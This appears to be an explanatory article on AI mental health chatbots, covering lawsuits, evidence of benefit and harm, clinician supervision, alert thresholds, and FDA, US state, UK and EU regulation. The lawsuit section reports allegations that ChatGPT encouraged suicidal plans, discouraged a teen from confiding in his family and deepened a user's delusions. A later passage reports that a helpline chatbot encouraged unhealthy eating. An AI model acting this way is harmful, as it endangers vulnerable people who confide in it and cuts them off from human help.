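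The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its response that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

More cases followed, and a court coordinated many of them into a single proceeding in California. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put their number at 33 on 1 December. It describes the case of a father who alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. He alleges that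 ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged the attempt.

In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and Nebraska, also filed separate but coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of illegal practices, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

OpenAI's general response, in its February update, was that initial filings often leave out relevant facts and that people should reserve judgement until the courts have examined them. It also promised to keep improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that in late 2026 the families did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

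A trial could bring out evidence that researchers rarely see, such as complete conversations and a company's internal warnings, and establish what probably happened to one person. But even 33 proven cases wouldn't be enough to work out the rate of harm, because nobody knows how many other people chatbots have harmed or how many they have kept alive.

### Compared with no help at all

Many people who use a chatbot for counselling have no therapist. According to Moore and colleagues, only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. The others often go without because of cost, stigma or a shortage of services. For them, comparing a chatbot with a good therapist is irrelevant, as Colby argued in the 1960s.

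Users also report benefits. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American adults with a diagnosed mental health condition who use language models. Almost half had used a model for support, and more than half of those found it helpful. Nine per cent had received replies that were dismissive, wrong or offensive. In a separate survey of more than a thousand users of the companion chatbot Replika, some said it had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. Like the lawsuits, these reports can't prove what would have happened without the chatbot.

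Human therapy carries risks too. In therapy trials, 5% to 10% of adults finish worse off than they started. The therapists in the Stanford-led study gave inappropriate replies 7% of the time, so a requirement that chatbots never harm anyone would also exclude human therapists.

But people get worse more often without treatment. In 2018 Pim Cuijpers and colleagues reviewed trials of therapy for depression that had counted how many people got worse. The median rate was 4% with therapy and 11% in the comparison groups. A chatbot could therefore harm some people and still reduce the number who get worse. Suppose 110 of 1,000 untreated people would get worse. If a chatbot prevents 40 of those cases but makes 10 other people worse, the total falls to 80. Most people would accept that if the 10 had a few bad weeks, but far fewer would if one of them died.

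The access argument is weaker when a chatbot replaces human help. According to Iftikhar and colleagues, the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot, then suspended the chatbot five days later because it encouraged unhealthy eating. This was a later version of Tessa, the chatbot tested in the 700-person trial. Individuals can also replace human help without noticing, by confiding in a chatbot instead of a friend or doctor who would have helped.

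Trials give some reason to expect a small benefit from chatbots for people with mild or moderate depression and no prospect of therapy. They give little guidance for people who are psychotic, manic or actively suicidal. The Therabot trial screened out all three groups, but they will be among the users of any unsupervised chatbot that is open to everyone.

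## Who supervises AI counselling, and what does the law require?

A clinician can supervise a chatbot by approving each reply before the client sees it, reading conversations afterwards, answering alerts from software that scans for signs of danger, or seeing the client between sessions with the chatbot. US federal rules usually require none of this if a company sells its chatbot for general wellness. But several states now forbid companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional.

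### Four kinds of supervision

A clinician can stop a bad reply from reaching the client only by checking it before it is sent. In the Swedish trial of AI-written homework feedback, a psychologist read every message but changed none, so the trial can't show whether the checking helped. Checking may take far less time than an ordinary course of CBT. The average Therabot user sent 260 messages, and checking the replies at 30 seconds each would take 130 minutes. But a client who writes at night would have to wait, unless the service employed a night shift. A clinician who has approved hundreds of good replies may also stop reading closely.

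Supervisors who read conversations afterwards don't delay the chatbot's replies, but they can't stop a client from seeing a bad one. If they read the conversation soon enough, they can correct a mistake while the client still remembers it, whereas a review a month later mostly helps future clients. Nicholas Jacobson, for example, told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that his staff monitored all of Therabot's messages in near real time.

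With automatic alerts, staff read only the conversations the software flags, so a small team can cover many clients. Therabot had a risk detector too, but people also read the conversations it didn't flag. If a company relies on the detector alone, no one on staff will catch the risks it misses.

A clinician who sees the client between AI sessions can notice things the client never typed, such as weight loss or a bruise, but a weekly appointment can't help in a crisis that starts the day after it. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the FDA's advisers that both self-guided tools and tools combined with human care helped untreated people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety. Self-guided tools generally saved money, while combined care increased overall spending. These findings cover digital tools in general, and one adviser, John Torous,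 was concerned that many of the underlying studies used waitlists or inactive controls.

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned clients of the same chatbot to different kinds of supervision. For now, the choice between them depends mostly on cost and judgement.

### What happens after an alert?

A risk detector typically gives each conversation a score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Let p be the probability that the client is in danger, M the harm of missing someone in danger and F the cost of a false alarm. An alert is worthwhile if

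p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a client in danger is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, staff should hear about any conversation with more than a 0.5% chance that the client is in danger. That means accepting many false alarms. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a day, and the client is in danger in 20 of them.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
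| Clients in danger who trigger an alert | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| False alarms | 100 | 998 |
| Staff time, at ten minutes an alert | 19 hours | 169 hours |

The low threshold finds six more people a day but takes 150 extra hours. It could still help fewer people if staff are overwhelmed. If they respond properly to 95% of alerts under the high threshold but only 60% under the low one, they help about 11.4 people a day with the high threshold and 10.8 with the low one. Brooke Trainum, a specialist in practice policy, told the FDA's advisers that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts.

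The chatbot can immediately ask directly about suicide and give the number of a crisis line. A clinician then has to read the conversation, try to reach the client and judge how immediate the danger is. If the client doesn't answer, the clinician must decide whether to call a relative or the emergency services. Those calls require a name, a location and preferably a contact the client has chosen in advance, and a service that asks only for an email address may have none of them. Someone should also check on the client later, since people who receive a crisis number don't always call it. False alarms waste time and can also hurt clients, because a person who is visited by police after a dark joke may never confide in anyone that way again.

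Chase Chick runs a company whose app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. An FDA adviser asked him how to stop companies from claiming human oversight while employing too few people. Chick proposed rules that would require enough licensed professionals for the number of users and hold licence holders accountable if they can't keep up. Holding clinicians accountable could be unfair when their employer sets the staffing.

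It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the chatbot's own mistakes. Jacobson thought developers should take most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, pointed out that liability now usually falls on whoever deploys a tool, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system.

### The same conversation under different rules

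For its November meeting, the FDA defined digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. Whether an app meets this definition depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Two companies could offer apps that run on the same language model with the same instructions, one advertised as help with everyday stress and the other as treatment for generalised anxiety disorder. A user could have an identical conversation with either app, but the second company would need the FDA's authorisation and the first might not.

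The FDA revised its policy on low-risk wellness products in January 2026. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) notes that the policy covers claims about stress management but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder, and that it never mentions AI. A rule based on claims lets regulators leave meditation apps alone and gives companies a reason not to promise cures. But it lets a company avoid review by claiming less, even if its users are just as ill. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's advisers about this grey area, in which companies market a product for one purpose and people use it for another.

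### What the FDA has done

The FDA asked its advisers about several hypothetical products, including a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The advisers thought the chatbot could widen access and shorten waits, but worried that it might miss signs of harm or give unsafe advice. They wanted it evaluated in steps, starting with clinician oversight.

Members considered sale without a prescription much riskier. For people already diagnosed, they would consider it only if the depression was mild and the diagnosis could be reliably verified. A chatbot that diagnosed users itself would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, which members thought current AI couldn't do reliably. They thought a product that diagnosed and treated several conditions would be the riskiest. For patients aged 21 or under, they wanted continuous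 clinician oversight even with a prescription.

The FDA has not yet turned this advice into rules for therapy chatbots. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices and asked for comments. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). An unsupervised chatbot for severe depression would rank high on both. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants it refined, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

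The FDA is also considering whether some devices should have to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do (PYMNTS, *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Patients, health providers and companies sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

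No generative chatbot for a mental health condition appears to have FDA authorisation. In November 2025, the head of the FDA's device centre told the advisers that none of the more than 1,200 authorised AI devices was such a chatbot. Moen, who writes for the maker of a mental health app, checked the FDA's list in September 2026 and found that it had grown to 1,614 devices but still included no generative product for mental health. The FDA has cleared other psychiatric software, most recently Motivista, a non-generative app that treats some symptoms of schizophrenia alongside a clinician's care.

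A pilot scheme called TEMPO offers another possible route. It includes devices for depression and anxiety, but only for use with clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. In July, the FDA (2026) announced the first participant, a glucose-monitoring programme.

### Six state laws

States license therapists, and most of the new laws build on that power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* and the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) came first. Utah permitted therapy chatbots under conditions the same year. In 2026, Tennessee restricted what companies can claim, and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) and the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) restricted the service.

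| State | Main prohibitions | What the law still allows | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it; letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients | Administrative work, notes, and treatment suggestions that a professional approves | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Offering AI specifically programmed to do a therapist's work; claiming that AI can provide professional care | Administrative work for professionals; self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care | Up to $15,000 per violation; discipline for professionals |
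| Utah | Selling or sharing users' identifiable health information; using what they type to target adverts for other products | Therapy chatbots that disclose they are AI | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | AI counselling without that claim | Private lawsuits |
| Rhode Island | Offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it; letting AI decide on treatment | AI conversations if the client consents and has an established relationship with a professional; FDA-cleared tools; approved research | State investigation, but no specific fine for offering AI therapy |
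| Vermont | Companies offering mental health services that no professional provides | AI tools if a professional reviews and approves the service; approved research | Attorney general and private lawsuits; discipline for professionals |

A Rhode Island therapist can have a client practise with a chatbot between sessions, but an Illinois therapist can't, however closely they supervise it. It is less clear whether Illinois would allow the Swedish arrangement, in which AI drafts feedback and a psychologist approves it. The Illinois Act lets AI generate recommendations that a professional approves, but it also limits AI to tasks that involve no therapeutic communication.

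Illinois makes the professional fully responsible for everything the AI produces. In Rhode Island the professional is responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but not for the vendor's design, algorithms or outputs. This is fairer to therapists, who can't inspect a language model's weights. However, Rhode Island's Act doesn't make the vendor responsible for its product, so an injured client would have to rely on other laws.

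Oddly, Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" covers a chatbot that clinicians have carefully designed for therapy, but arguably not a general-purpose one. Illinois's law may cover more, because its definition of therapy includes services to "improve" mental health as well as to diagnose or treat it. But it exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, and a company could argue that its chatbot qualifies for that exemption.

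Rhode Island exempts tools that the FDA has cleared, and Vermont lets professionals prescribe or recommend them. Those provisions don't yet cover any generative chatbots, since the FDA hasn't authorised any for mental health. Both states also exempt approved research, because of which companies can run the trials they need to gather evidence for authorisation. The Illinois Act has no research exception, but a later state bill proposed a limited one for clinical research.

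Utah's definition includes chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, whether or not they are advertised that way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after seven days without use and whenever the user asks, according to the National Law Review. The Utah Legislature (2025) lets chatbots recommend a particular licensed professional. Under Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, a company accused of breaking the state's professional licensing law can defend itself by showing that it follows a written safety policy and keeps the required records. The policy must describe how licensed professionals helped develop the chatbot and how the company tests it. This defence rewards careful development, but a company can qualify for it without showing that clients recover.

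Tennessee's law is less than a page long, according to LexBlog (2026). Idaho passed a similar law at about the same time, according to *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (MultiState). Colorado and Maine have joined the states that ban AI therapy, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

Companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting personal relationship, have separate rules in some states. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) describes Rhode Island's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue, so it could apply to a product that isn't presented as therapy. A companion chatbot will have to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis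 service immediately, and remind all users at the start and every three hours that it isn't human. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often their safety protocols were activated. Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day. New York and California already have companion chatbot laws with some similar duties.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, too, mental health chatbots count as medical devices only if they have a medical purpose. On 23 November 2026 the MHRA launched the AI in Mental Health Airlock with NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to use. In this regulatory sandbox, regulators work with developers, clinicians and people who have had mental health problems to find out how to assess these products. NICE can try out new evaluation methods there without affecting its live decisions. The charitable foundation Wellcome funds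 the wider programme. The Airlock has only begun to take applications, so it has no findings yet, and it doesn't itself change the rules for chatbots already in use.

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. It covers an app sold to treat depression, but generally not one sold for wellbeing. The EU's AI Act applies more widely. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required providers to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, but neither provision requires a clinician to be involved.

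The AI Act sets stricter duties, including human oversight, for AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest.

### Prohibition, licensing or disclosure?

In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association told people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy. It warned that these products lack sufficient evidence and regulation, and called for better research, stronger privacy laws and a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. The advisory is not legally binding, and lawmakers disagree about how much further the law should go.

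Supporters of a ban can argue that no state would let an untrained person open a counselling practice, so none should let a company do it with software. Clients struggle to judge the quality of therapy, especially when they are very ill. A ban also spares regulators from evaluating a new model every few months.

But banning AI therapy doesn't increase the supply of human therapists. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could be denying its residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. No trial has yet shown that an unsupervised chatbot is safe and effective. Still, if one turns out to help, people who can't afford a therapist will lose most from the ban.

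Regulators could license a chatbot to counsel people once its maker had shown that it was safe and worked. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggested to the FDA's advisers that regulators borrow from how clinicians earn credentials. They could assess the development team, review transcripts or simulated sessions, and keep monitoring the product. Requiring evidence before licensing would give companies a reason to find out whether their chatbots help.

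However, a licence is weaker evidence of a chatbot's competence than of a person's. Someone who passes a clinical exam can usually do related things that the exam didn't test, and will have much the same skills next month. We can't safely assume either of a language model. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the advisers that models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams but also gave confident answers to impossible questions. A licence would therefore have to depend on more than an exam. If it also had to be renewed after each update, and renewal became slow enough, licensed chatbots would be worse than unlicensed ones.

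A requirement to disclose AI use and refer people in crisis to help is cheaper and can also cover general-purpose chatbots. In the Swedish trial, telling participants that AI had written their feedback didn't detectably weaken the treatment.

Most people who confide in ChatGPT already know it is a program, which limits the value of reminding them. Tom Maddox, one of the FDA's advisers, argued that reminders can't overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may need to limit what those systems do. Crisis referrals depend on the chatbot detecting the crisis, and they don't help a client who spends a year on useless exercises but never becomes suicidal.

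Governments could combine these approaches by requiring trial evidence from any company that claims to treat a disorder, and crisis procedures from the maker of any chatbot that many people confide in, whatever the maker calls it. A general-purpose chatbot could still give poor therapy, but its maker would have to prepare for the users most likely to come to serious harm.
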